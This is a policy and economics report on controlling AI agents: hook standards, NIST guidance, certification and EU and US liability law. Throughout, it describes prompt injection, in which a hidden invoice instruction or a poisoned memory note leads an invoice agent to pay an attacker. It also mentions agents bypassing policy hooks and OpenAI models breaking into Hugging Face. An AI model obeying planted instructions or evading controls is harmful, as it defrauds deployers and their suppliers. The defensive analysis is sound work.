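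Some of the flaws are in software used to confine agents. Anthropic lists one in Firecracker and another in runc, a widely used program for starting containers. Both involved writing to parts of the host computer that should have been off limits. A retailer that runs its own copy of either program has to hear about the flaw and install the fix. It may not have long, because attackers can use AI to work out from a published fix how to exploit unpatched systems.

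### Who pays maintainers now

The flood of reports has brought in new money and engineers. In June 2026, 19 organizations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the Linux Foundation in launching Akrites. Akrites' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, commits the organizations to supply engineers or pay for them, but doesn't specify how much anyone will pay. A shared security team will coordinate reports so that maintainers don't get the same report from dozens of companies. If a critical package has no maintainer, Akrites promises to act as "maintainer of last resort".

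A second coalition, Athena, had developed more than 2,000 patches across 500 projects by late June, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). Red Hat and its owner IBM started another effort, Lightwell, for the software Red Hat's business customers use. Because those customers pay, Red Hat has a dependable reason to fund the repairs, but it has less reason to repair software they don't use.

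Free controls also depend on public registries, the services from which developers download software packages. Microsoft distributes its toolkit through two of them, PyPI and npm. In September, companies jointly committed to help fund such registries (OpenSSF, *Sustainable Package Registries*, 2026). OpenSSF, the Linux Foundation's security group, considers current funding inadequate because infrastructure and security costs are rising (Woollacott, *Firms pledge increased financial support for public package registries*, 2026).

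Much of this help will probably go to software that is already widely used. That is a sensible use of limited money, but a new tool for undoing agents' actions might not count as critical if it has only a few hundred users. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA launched in July, comes closer to filling this gap. It aims to build an "open defense stack for agents", though some big names had not joined (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*).

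### When a sponsor changes its priorities

Suppose keeping the free tool up to date costs $150,000 a year and is worth $500 a year to each of the 1,000 firms, or $500,000 in total. The platform will pay as long as the tool brings in more than $150,000 a year in related sales. If those sales fall to $100,000, the platform has reason to stop, even though the tool is still worth $500,000 a year to the firms.

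In October 2025 Microsoft introduced Agent Framework as the successor to AutoGen, a free framework that many developers used to build systems of several agents. Microsoft said AutoGen would still get important fixes but no major new features. A company that had built its approval steps in AutoGen could keep using them, but would have to rebuild them in another framework to get major new features.

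The Agent Governance Toolkit could face similar pressure. Microsoft gains if the free toolkit brings customers to Azure, but loses revenue if they use it instead of buying its paid product, Agent 365. There is no sign that Microsoft has held the toolkit back for this reason. But Rubinlake found that one person had done most of the work on it, so development could slow if that person changed jobs.

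Anyone may fork the toolkit, which means copying its code and continuing to develop it without Microsoft. This can work well when large companies need the software. In March 2024 the company behind Redis, a popular database, adopted a more restrictive license. Within about a week the Linux Foundation launched a free fork called Valkey, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle. Such backers would be hard to find for a control used mostly by small retailers.

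Microsoft hopes to hand the toolkit to a foundation, but had not done so when Rubinlake assessed it. The transfer would stop Microsoft from changing the project's direction on its own. But someone would still have to pay the engineers, as was true of OpenSSL, which already had a foundation when the Heartbleed bug was discovered.

A retailer can depend less on the toolkit by writing its rules in a format that other products use. The toolkit accepts rules in Cedar, the language AWS uses for its agent gateway. If Microsoft stopped supporting the toolkit, a retailer with Cedar rules would have to rename some actions and reconnect its agent, but it could keep much of the logic for which suppliers the agent may pay.

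## What standards bodies and certifiers supply

A retailer that writes its rules in a common language such as Cedar still has to connect them to each agent it uses, because every framework pauses its agents at different points and describes their actions differently. More free code doesn't solve this, because the makers of competing frameworks have to agree on where outside controls attach. A technical standard records that agreement. Other standards set out what counts as adequate, such as how quickly a canceled login must stop working. Certifiers then check whether a product meets the standard.

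### Why two platforms may fail to agree

Suppose two platforms each have their own runtime hook for outside controls. If both used the same hook, security vendors could write one product for both, and each platform would gain $10 million instead of the $2 million it gains with separate hooks. But the platform that adopted its rival's hook would have to spend $4 million rewriting its software.

| | B uses A's hook | B keeps its own hook |
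|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its own hook** | A gains $10 million, B gains $6 million | Each gains $2 million |
| **A uses B's hook** | Each loses $2 million | A gains $6 million, B gains $10 million |

Each platform would rather switch to the other's hook than have both keep their own, because switching gains it $6 million instead of $2 million. But it would gain even more if the other switched, so each has a reason to keep its own hook. If they choose at the same time without talking, the only stable outcome that treats them alike is for each to keep its own hook with 75% probability. They then fail to agree about 63% of the time and gain an average of $4 million each, less than the $6 million either would gain by agreeing to switch.

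Delay makes agreement harder because switching hooks becomes more expensive as customers write more rules for the existing ones. Once switching costs more than $8 million, neither platform will do it, although a common hook would still leave the two better off in total if switching cost less than $16 million.

A standards body can offer a design that neither of two rival platforms owns. If switching to it cost each platform $2 million, each would gain $8 million, and neither would depend on the other for future changes.

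### Two specifications called ACS

Zenity, which sells security software for agents, and other contributors launched the Agent Control Standard on May 27, 2026. In June, Microsoft released the Agent Control Specification, which is also abbreviated ACS. Microsoft had earlier called its specification Agent Shield, according to Geordie AI's *Geordie Extends Microsoft Partnership to Support Agent Control Specification*. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation, so that standard is called "the OWASP standard" here.

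Both rely on the same mechanism. Suppose a hidden instruction has led the invoice agent to try to pay a new account. The model can't pay anyone itself. It writes a request to use the payment tool, and ordinary software, called the host, carries out the request. Before making a payment, the host pauses at the hook and sends the policy software the account number, the amount and other facts, such as what the agent has done so far. The retailer's policy might require a clerk to approve any payment to an account that changed in the past week. Depending on the policy software's decision, the host makes the payment, blocks it or asks the clerk.

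The hidden instruction does not affect a rule that only compares dates and account numbers. Microsoft's design also allows rules that rely on another language model's output, and the instruction could influence those.

The host has to enforce the verdict, and some agents may never request one. Aviatrix's *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* warns that a framework can't guarantee that every agent will load and follow its policy. Aviatrix sells a network firewall as the remedy, but the point is sound. If one of a retailer's agents bypasses the hook, the hook can't protect the retailer from what that agent does.

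| | OWASP standard | Microsoft's specification |
|---|---|---|
| What it mainly defines | Messages between an agent and a separate "Guardian Agent" | A rule file, and software that reads it and returns a verdict |
| Where it can intervene | 16 hooks, at least six of them mandatory | Eight points |
| Verdicts | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
| History of the session | A running record that can only be added to | Whatever the host supplies with each request |
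| Maturity | Version 0.1.0 | Public preview |

The two overlap most at the tool call, where an invoice agent can do damage. Both can check a request before the tool runs and the result afterward. A program could easily translate "modify" into "transform", but "warn" and "defer" have no direct counterparts.

Rules about memory are harder to translate between the two standards. A planted instruction might get the agent to save a note that a supplier has changed banks, and then act on it a week later. OWASP's Agent Control Standard has a hook for saving to memory. Microsoft's specification doesn't, so a rule would have to catch the note as a tool call, or later when the host includes it in the text it sends to the model. Microsoft's specification does have points immediately before and after each call to the model, while the OWASP standard's nearest hooks are at the start and end of a turn.

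Microsoft's software keeps no memory between requests, but Microsoft says the host can include earlier tool calls in the information it sends. A rule could then block payment to an account that the agent had changed earlier in the same session. This would catch the combination of permitted actions that Microsoft's toolkit otherwise misses, as long as the retailer's developers record the change and pass it on.

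### Who has adopted them

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* page quotes 11 partners. KPMG and Aviatrix describe using the specification in a private preview, and IBM refers to agents it built for clients through its experience with it. Geordie AI's product can import and export rules in Microsoft's format, so customers can write a rule in that product and enforce it elsewhere. Some of the other endorsements give less evidence of use, such as Zscaler's, which is about agent identity and doesn't mention the specification.

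Microsoft has also made the specification the policy layer of version 5.0 of its free Agent Governance Toolkit, which gives the specification a ready-made group of users. But the toolkit's version already differs from the original. It treats a change to the agent's request as a separate verdict, whereas the original attached such changes to other verdicts.

The OWASP standard has fewer named adopters. Fogel (2026), in *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents*, wrote that Pillar Security, a founding contributor, was adopting it across its products. WitnessAI, a sponsor of the OWASP project, called the standard an important step, which isn't a commitment to use it. According to the roadmap in one copy of the Agent Control Standard's code, a working sample would come in version 1, and the changes that would let two common agent protocols carry a refusal would not come until version 3.

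Other companies have their own designs. Strands Agents, a developer framework, uses five verdicts. One of them, "guide", cancels an action and tells the model how to try again. Neither ACS has a separate verdict for this. Docker's *Hooks* describes a system that runs the customer's commands at set points while an agent works.

The two ACS projects show little sign of converging. Microsoft's launch post and documentation don't mention the OWASP standard, and OWASP's September announcement doesn't mention Microsoft's specification. A guardian built to the OWASP standard could still use Microsoft's software to reach its verdicts, but someone would have to write and maintain the connection.

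Adapters, which translate between a specification and a particular framework, may matter more to customers than a merger of specifications. In *Microsoft ACS Adds Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), WinBuzzer lists LangChain, OpenAI's toolkit and CrewAI among the frameworks that Microsoft's adapters may cover, and judges that adoption depends on the adapters as much as on the specification. But good adapters make differences between specifications easier to manage, so they also give the platforms less reason to agree on one.

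### Meeting the minimum

A standard for hooks specifies where a rule attaches but doesn't ensure that the rule is any good. The retailer could connect its agent to every hook and still load a policy that allows everything. Microsoft's tests check that its software gives the same verdict in different programming languages, so the retailer can expect a flawed rule to have the same flaws in all of them.

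Companies can adopt the OWASP standard in layers. The mandatory core includes protection against replayed messages and a running record of the session. It doesn't require cryptographic signatures, a list of the agent's components or activity records that other monitoring products can read. These limited requirements make the standard practical for small developers to adopt. But two products can truthfully claim to follow it even if one records far more than the other, so buyers need to ask which layers each supports.

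OWASP's guidance on risks comes closer to describing what a good policy should cover. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, includes attackers redirecting an agent's goals, misuse of tools and poisoned memory (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025). The project also drew on thousands of real incidents for the 2026 edition of its separate list for language-model applications. "Excessive agency", meaning that a system has more tools or permissions than it needs, now ranks third on that list.

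The retailer can learn from these lists that it should restrict the payment tool, but not whether the limit should be $500 or $50,000, and nobody has to follow the lists.

### Vendors at the table

The people who write these documents often work for companies that sell the controls. Rock Lambros, Zenity's director of AI standards, is a core member of OWASP's agent security group, co-leads its language-model Top 10 and contributes to AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, according to Zenity's profile of Lambros. Lambros also helps coordinate the Agent Control Standard with its co-creator Michael Bargury, Zenity's chief technology officer. Zenity says Bargury also co-leads OWASP's project for scoring AI vulnerabilities. The company has published an article on how its product implements the 2026 Top 10.

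This doesn't show that Zenity has shaped any standard to favor itself. The launch statement of the Agent Control Standard promises that no single company will own or control the specification, and the standard's license lets anyone copy and change its text. Vendors also know a lot about attacks, and without their unpaid work there might be no standard.

Deployers have much less reason than vendors to attend standards meetings. Suppose weakening one clause of a standard would save each of three vendors $500,000 and cost each of 10,000 deployers $300. The deployers would lose $3 million in total, twice what the vendors would save, but no deployer would send an engineer to months of meetings over $300. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions that those who engage early may shape standards before the standards influence purchasing and supervision. A large bank can act on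 that advice more easily than a small retailer.

Vendors may also affect which subjects get a standard. Both ACS designs cover inspection and blocking, which many companies already sell, but neither has a verdict for undoing a completed action.

### What NIST has finished

NIST's center for AI standards announced its AI Agent Standards Initiative on February 17, 2026, as Rushali (2026) notes in *NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative (CAISI)*. NIST asked for comments by March 9 on securing agents and by April 2 on a concept paper about agent identity. By October the center had a new name, and NIST had begun to write "super intelligence" in its documents where it had earlier written "AI".

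NIST has since published blog posts on agent identity. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. In October, Booth (2026) set out principles for systems that manage agent identities in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Vendors can learn from these posts, but the posts aren't standards they can conform to.

In September, NIST (2026) released the final version of a more general guideline on access tokens, the digital passes that let software into a system. It is meant to help organizations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. Agents use tokens too, so much of the advice should apply to them.

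NIST also works on control overlays, which are sets of security controls selected from its existing catalog and adapted to a particular kind of system. NIST's August 2025 plan included one overlay for a single agent and another for several agents working together. For the retailer, an overlay could reduce a catalog of more than a thousand entries to a list its staff could work through.

The most developed guidance on agents is about incidents. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Its ten voluntary practices cover technical controls, monitoring, evidence, shutdown, checks before restarting an agent, and warnings to affected parties, the government and the public. Vendors sell little for several of these stages, and some of the practices protect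 outsiders.

The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them. It defines a control incident as one where neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to act as it did. An invoice agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction therefore falls outside the definition, though the retailer could use many of the same practices to respond.

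In November, NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which sets out common terms for attacks on AI and ways to reduce them. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft focuses on agents and is open for comment until December 18. Shared terms would help the retailer compare two vendors that currently describe the same attack in different words.

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Does it bind a retailer? |
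|---|---|---|
| Posts on agent identity | Published as blog posts | No |
| Guideline on access tokens | Final | Not by itself |
| Practices for agent incidents | Final, version 1.0 | No, they are voluntary |
| Terms for attacks on AI | Draft, open for comment | No |

A finished NIST document is usually still only guidance. It becomes a requirement when a law, a regulator or a contract makes it one.

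### Drafts for the internet

The Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its author renews it. Before a draft can become a standard, a working group normally has to adopt it, others have to review it, and the IETF's leadership has to approve it. So a vendor that advertises support for an "IETF draft" may be supporting one person's proposal.

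*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) is one such proposal. OAuth is the usual way to give one piece of software limited access to another. Under the February draft, an agent's access token would include the agent's task and limits, who delegated the work, and when a human has to be involved. The retailer's bank could then check the token to see that the agent may pay invoices of up to $5,000 on behalf of the accounts department. Cruz submitted the draft as an individual, and it was due to expire on August 6 unless renewed.

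A June draft by van Bussel (2026), *Agent Capability and Profile Model (ACPM)*, proposes a common way to describe what an agent can do. Van Bussel intends it as an informational document, so it wouldn't become an internet standard even if the IETF published it.

The slow process gives reviewers time to find mistakes before thousands of products contain them, but vendors can't wait for it. Okta went from a roadmap to a widely available product for agent identity in 11 months, and customers are already writing rules for it. Finishing a standard doesn't guarantee adoption either. The OpenID Foundation's specifications for security warnings are final but have spread slowly.

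### How a test keeps good products on the market

Certification addresses the lemons problem. In the earlier example, half the controls were worth $100,000 to a retailer and half were worth $10,000. Good vendors left because retailers would pay only the average value, $55,000, for controls that cost those vendors $60,000 to supply.

Suppose a certifier now tests all of them. Every effective control passes, but so do half the ineffective ones. Out of 100 controls, 50 good ones and 25 bad ones get a certificate, so two-thirds of the certified products are good. A certified control is worth

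2/3 × $100,000 + 1/3 × $10,000 = $70,000

on average. A good vendor can charge this and earn $10,000 per sale, so it stays in the market. Even a test that half the bad products pass can be useful.

The test also makes the market less fragile. Good vendors now stay if at least about 38% of the controls on sale are good, instead of 56%. But the certifier's fee comes out of the good vendor's $10,000, so a test that costs $12,000 per customer would drive the good vendors away again.

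Retesting can undermine certification. If a bad product has an independent 50% chance of passing each attempt and its vendor can hide failures, three-quarters of bad products will pass within two attempts. The average value of a certified control then drops to about $61,400. A third attempt lowers it to $58,000, which is less than a good control costs to supply. A certifier therefore needs to limit retests or publish failures, even though the vendors who pay its fees would prefer neither.

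A pass mark also gives vendors little reason to go beyond it. If a filter has to stop 90% of test attacks, a vendor whose filter stops 91% gets the same certificate as one whose filter stops 99%. The better vendor can win extra customers only if the certifier publishes the scores.

### When the certified websites were worse

The economist Benjamin Edelman found a case where certified websites were more likely to be untrustworthy than uncertified ones, so relying on the certification would have misled buyers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, first presented in 2006, compared sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy, with other popular sites. SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software, rated 5.4% of the certified sites untrustworthy, but only 2.5% of the others.

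Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe checked applicants too lightly, and that sites with something to hide had more to gain from a seal. A famous shop can attract customers without one. Suppose that 250 of 10,000 websites are dishonest, and that a certifier takes no bribes but accepts every applicant. If one in ten honest sites and one in five dishonest sites buy a seal, about 4.9% of the sites with seals are dishonest, compared with 2.2% of those without.

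TRUSTe certified privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for a broader range of bad behavior, so a site could keep its privacy promises and still get a poor rating. This makes the result less damning for TRUSTe, but it doesn't help visitors who took the seal as a sign that the site was safe. The difference remained when Edelman looked only at complex commercial sites.

BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, had somewhat tougher requirements, and Edelman found that its seal was a modestly good sign that a site was trustworthy. The problem was therefore a seal that bad sites could get as easily as good ones, rather than certification itself.

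Certifiers can also fail to carry out the repeat checks they promise. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission said that TRUSTe had skipped its promised annual reviews more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the case.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to certify them. AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. An auditor reviews the applicant's policies and controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether it leaks data, gives false answers or misuses its tools.

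The certificate lasts a year, but the standard calls for outside testing at least every three months. Frequent testing matters because an agent's model can change at any time. If a vendor replaces the model on a random day, the new model will run untested for an average of about six and a half weeks with quarterly tests, compared with 26 weeks with annual tests. A careful vendor would also test the agent as soon as the model changed.

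The company that sells the agent pays for the certification, so auditors and testers have a reason to keep it happy, as TRUSTe did with the websites it certified. AIUC also gains when more companies want certificates. But its insurance business gives it a reason to certify carefully, since insurers will stop working with it if the agents it certifies keep causing expensive claims.

The public evidence so far consists mostly of announcements by companies that passed. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reported that its agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult cases. The number of tests is of little use without the number of failures. If none of 5,000 attacks succeeded and real attacks resembled them, the true success rate would very likely be below 0.06%. If 100 succeeded, the rate would be about 2%, and an attacker with unlimited attempts would soon get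 through.

A buyer would also want to know how many applicants failed, how many tried again, and whether certified agents have fewer incidents than similar uncertified agents. Edelman could answer the last question for websites because somebody else had tested them all the same way. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of AIUC-1.

Testers examine an agent with certain tools and permissions. Even a well-tested agent changes when a retailer connects it to a bank account, a supplier database and an inbox that strangers can write to. To find out whether a certificate covers paying invoices, the retailer has to ask the vendor whether anyone tested the agent with a payment tool switched on.

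## What law and liability can require

A vendor can ignore a standard or a certificate unless a customer or the law demands it. Lawmakers can improve safety in three ways. They can set minimum requirements in advance, for example that any agent with access to a bank account must keep logs. They can impose liability, which makes whoever caused harm pay for it afterward. Or they can require disclosure, so that a company must tell victims or regulators what went wrong.

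### When rules work better than lawsuits

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that favor either rules or liability.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability lets the firm choose its precautions, which works well if the firm understands its own risks. A retailer, for example, knows which accounts its AI agent can reach, but it knows much less about how often hidden instructions fool the underlying model. A regulator could learn that by collecting reports from thousands of firms.

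How well liability works also depends on whether the firm can pay for the harm it causes and whether anyone will make it pay. If 200 suppliers each lose $300, none of them will hire a lawyer over it. The maintainers of RubyGems couldn't have sued anyone in the four months before researchers linked the attack on their library to OpenAI's agents.

The last is the cost of running the system. Inspectors have to check careful firms as well as careless ones, while courts get involved only after something goes wrong. But a lawsuit over whether the model, the toolkit or the retailer's settings caused a bad payment could cost far more than an inspection.

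### When the retailer can't pay for the harm

Shavell puts the second and third considerations into a formula in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A firm that faces only liability chooses its spending on care, x, to minimize

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, h is the harm to others, y is what the firm's assets can cover, and q is the chance that victims sue. Society would want the firm to minimize x + p(x) · h. The firm therefore spends too little if its assets don't cover the harm or if victims don't always sue.

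In the earlier spending example, a breach would cost the retailer $1 million and outsiders $3 million. The retailer spends $100,000 when it considers only its own loss, but the right amount is $300,000. If the law makes it pay for the outside harm but it has only $1.25 million left to pay with, it spends $200,000, which is still $100,000 too little. It spent the same amount when reputation and contracts shifted $1.25 million onto it. The table also includes the possibility that victims sue only half the time.

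| What happens after a breach | Retailer's security spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have no claim | $100,000 | 20% |
| Half of cases lead to a suit, and the retailer can pay $1.25 million | About $155,000 | 16% |
| Every case leads to a suit, and the retailer can pay $1.25 million | $200,000 | 13% |
| Half of cases lead to a suit, and the retailer can pay in full | About $216,000 | 13% |
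| Every case leads to a suit, and the retailer can pay in full | $300,000 | 10% |

If victims sue half the time, a court could compensate by doubling damages from $3 million to $6 million. This would give a retailer with $6 million in assets the right incentive. A retailer with $1.25 million would pay $1.25 million either way, so its spending on safety controls wouldn't change. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy. A firm could make the problem worse by running its agents through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing.

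### One rule for different firms

A safety rule works even on firms with no assets, but a regulator that can't tell firms apart has to set the same rule for all. Suppose a second retailer's agent can cause a $1 million loss that falls entirely on the retailer, so the right amount for it to spend on safety is $100,000. The best single rule would require both retailers to spend about $216,000, which is too little for the first and more than twice the right amount for the second.

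| | First retailer spends | Second retailer spends | Combined cost above the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $300,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Liability, when the first retailer can pay outsiders $1.25 million | $200,000 | $100,000 | About $33,000 |
| One rule for both | $216,000 | $216,000 | About $65,000 |
| Liability, when outsiders can never collect | $100,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |

Liability therefore works better than the rule if outsiders can recover a fair part of their loss, while the rule works better if they can recover nothing. Shavell finds that using both is usually better than using either alone. The regulator can then set a lower minimum, which burdens safer firms less, because liability leads more dangerous firms to exceed it. Adding liability doesn't help if it is too weak to make any firm exceed the minimum.

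A regulator could also sort firms by risk and require $300,000 only from those whose agents can harm outsiders, but regulators often lack the information to do this. In *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (2010), Moore argued that computer security was poorly suited to both regulation and liability. Firms hid their incidents, so regulators didn't know what to require, and victims often couldn't collect damages. Moore therefore favored mandatory disclosure, but warned that better information alone doesn't remove an externality.

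Moore also discusses making a third party liable, which can make sense when the wrongdoer is out of reach and someone else is well placed to stop the harm. In 2006, for example, the US Congress required payment companies to block transactions with internet gambling sites. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice may be anonymous or abroad, but the bank can see that the account number is new, and a platform can see the same hidden text reaching a thousand customers. However, a platform that pays for every fraud but gains little from each honest payment may block too many honest ones.

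### Cash machines in the United States and Britain

The cash machine disputes that prompted Anderson's work are the best-known evidence that liability affects security. Unlike American banks, British banks could leave the burden of proof to the customer. They spent more on security but suffered more fraud. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff who knew that the bank wouldn't take complaints seriously.

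Banks could have fixed most of the weaknesses that led to fraud. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson surveyed failures in banking systems and found that most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, not from broken codes.

The British rule also made it easy to understate the problem. Before customers went to court, the minister responsible for banking claimed that cash machines made one error in 1.5 million transactions. Under pressure from lawyers, the claimed rate rose in stages to one in 34,000. At about a billion transactions a year, the first figure implies fewer than 700 errors and the second about 30,000. In one criminal case, a taxi driver was accused of stealing £50 from a colleague whose account showed an unexplained withdrawal. The bank said its systems were secure, but it backed down when the defense demanded the evidence, and the case collapsed.

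This comparison covers countries without published fraud totals, so other differences between the banks may explain part of the result. But the same reasoning applies to an agent's logs. Good records can hurt the retailer when its suppliers have the burden of proof. If the retailer instead had to prove that its agent didn't send a false invoice, it would want complete records.

### What breach notices achieved

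Researchers have better data on compulsory disclosure because US states adopted breach notification laws at different times. California's law took effect in 2003, and by the end of 2009, 45 states required companies to tell people when a breach exposed their personal information. These laws can reduce harm by prompting people to take precautions, such as freezing their credit reports, and by giving companies a reason to prevent breaches so they avoid the expense and embarrassment of sending notices.

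In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimated that state disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from every state between 2002 and 2009, grouped into half-years, for a total of 800 observations. They compared the change in complaints in states that adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't, accounting for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

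The complaints cover identity theft from all causes, including stolen wallets, and many victims never complain. Romanosky and colleagues couldn't count breaches instead, because the laws themselves make more breaches public. They found no sign that states with more identity theft had adopted laws sooner, which would have distorted the comparison.

Later studies disagree about whether the laws worked. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, and no decrease in misuse of the data over the longer term. Greenwood and Vaaler suggest that inconsistent standards and poor public information may be the reason.

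*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) found that the effects of these laws depend on their details. The study compared each state with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the law changed.

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Company must also notify a state regulator | About 10% fewer |
| Law also covers encrypted data | About 10% fewer |
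| Basic duty to notify, or a right for victims to sue | About 3–5% fewer |
| Company must send notices even when it judges the risk to be low | About 5% more |

The last result may be partly due to people checking their accounts after a notice and reporting thefts they would otherwise have missed. It could also mean people stop reading notices when they get too many.

A law on agent incidents could apply these findings by requiring most reports to go to a regulator and suppliers to be warned only when they can act on the warning, for example by checking an account number. Reports can also make the other instruments work better. Moore points out that the Federal Trade Commission learned of many of the security failures it acted against because state laws forced companies to disclose them.

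### The EU AI Act after the delay

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest safety law that applies to agents, but most of its detailed requirements have not taken effect. It has no separate category for agents, but according to the *EU AI Act FAQ*, the Act's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents."

Most of the requirements depend on what a system is for. High-risk uses include hiring, education, credit, insurance and critical infrastructure. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, while one that pays a retailer's suppliers probably isn't. The European Commission is still working out the boundaries of the high-risk category and consulted on draft guidelines until June 2026. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* lists agentic systems among the subjects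 the guidelines clarify.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, resist attacks, and let a person oversee them and stop them safely. The developer must build in these controls. The deployer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee the system. The Act therefore makes several framework-level controls mandatory. Putting duties on both companies matters because, as Laufer and colleagues showed, a weak rule that binds only the downstream company can lead the upstream one to do less about safety.

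These requirements were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Cooley, a law firm, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for systems with listed uses, and August 2, 2028, for AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices.

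Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, so vendors have some reason to launch early with weak logs. The exemption may not last long for agents, because their makers change them often.

Since August 2, 2026, developers of new AI systems have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty applies when the retailer's agent corresponds with a supplier's staff. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these requirements for general-purpose models in August 2026.

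The AI Office also supervises agents that a company builds on its own model, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the office can inspect such companies on site or remotely. A national authority would normally supervise an agent that a retailer builds on someone else's model. An incident involving both kinds of agent could require the two regulators to share information.

### Europe's rules on reporting and defective products

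The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. From December 11, 2027, products must also have secure default settings, get security updates and record relevant internal activity.

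This law covers agents that customers install, as it does other software. It usually doesn't cover an agent that customers use only through a website, unless the agent is a necessary part of a product they install. A retailer that builds an agent only for itself isn't a manufacturer, so it has nothing to report. The law concerns security, so it could cover a flaw that lets hidden instructions take over an agent, but it wouldn't cover an agent paying the same invoice twice by mistake.

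The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes software makers liable for harm from defective products, even if the victim can't show that the maker was careless. Each EU country has to pass laws to implement it, and it applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A model provider can also be liable if its model is a defective component of the agent. Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability to victims.

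The directive protects people rather than businesses. It covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. The retailer can't claim under it for a fraudulent payment, and its suppliers can't claim for false invoices. But if a defective personal agent deletes someone's family photos, its maker may have to pay to recover them. Makers of consumer agents therefore have a new reason to include backups, a control that vendors rarely sell.

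The directive also makes it riskier to withhold records. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has a plausible case. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective. This presumption brings the law closer to the American rule on cash machines, although the victim still has to show some link between the product and the harm.

### California and the federal bills

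California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 1, 2026. The first, SB 53, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. The largest must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all of these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers some cases in which a developer loses control of a model, mostly those where people get hurt or the risk of catastrophe rises. An agent that only costs other companies money could easily fall outside the law.

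The second law, AB 316, covers ordinary deployers. When someone sues a company that developed, modified or used AI, the company can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care or that someone else was at fault. AB 316 doesn't require any safety controls, but it removes one defense a company could use to avoid paying for harm that resulted from not having them.

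| Law | Does it reach agents? | What it requires, and of whom | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Only for certain uses | Logs, human oversight, a way to stop, and security, mostly from developers | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | Through the underlying model | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports from model providers | August 2, 2025, with fines possible a year later | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
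| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Mainly agents sold as software | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents from manufacturers | September 11, 2026 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue |
| Product Liability Directive | Yes, if they harm individuals | Compensation from makers, but no particular control | Products sold after December 9, 2026 | No fine, only damages |
| California SB 53 | Through the most powerful models | Safety plans and incident reports from their developers | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation |
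| California AB 316 | Yes | No control; limits the defenses of developers and users | January 1, 2026 | None of its own |

The limit on the European fines is normally the higher of the two amounts, but the AI Act applies the lower one to small companies.

The United States has no comparable federal law, but senators introduced two relevant bills in September 2025. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers whose carelessness or defective designs harmed them, but it would not require any specific safety control. Deployers could also be liable if they substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it.

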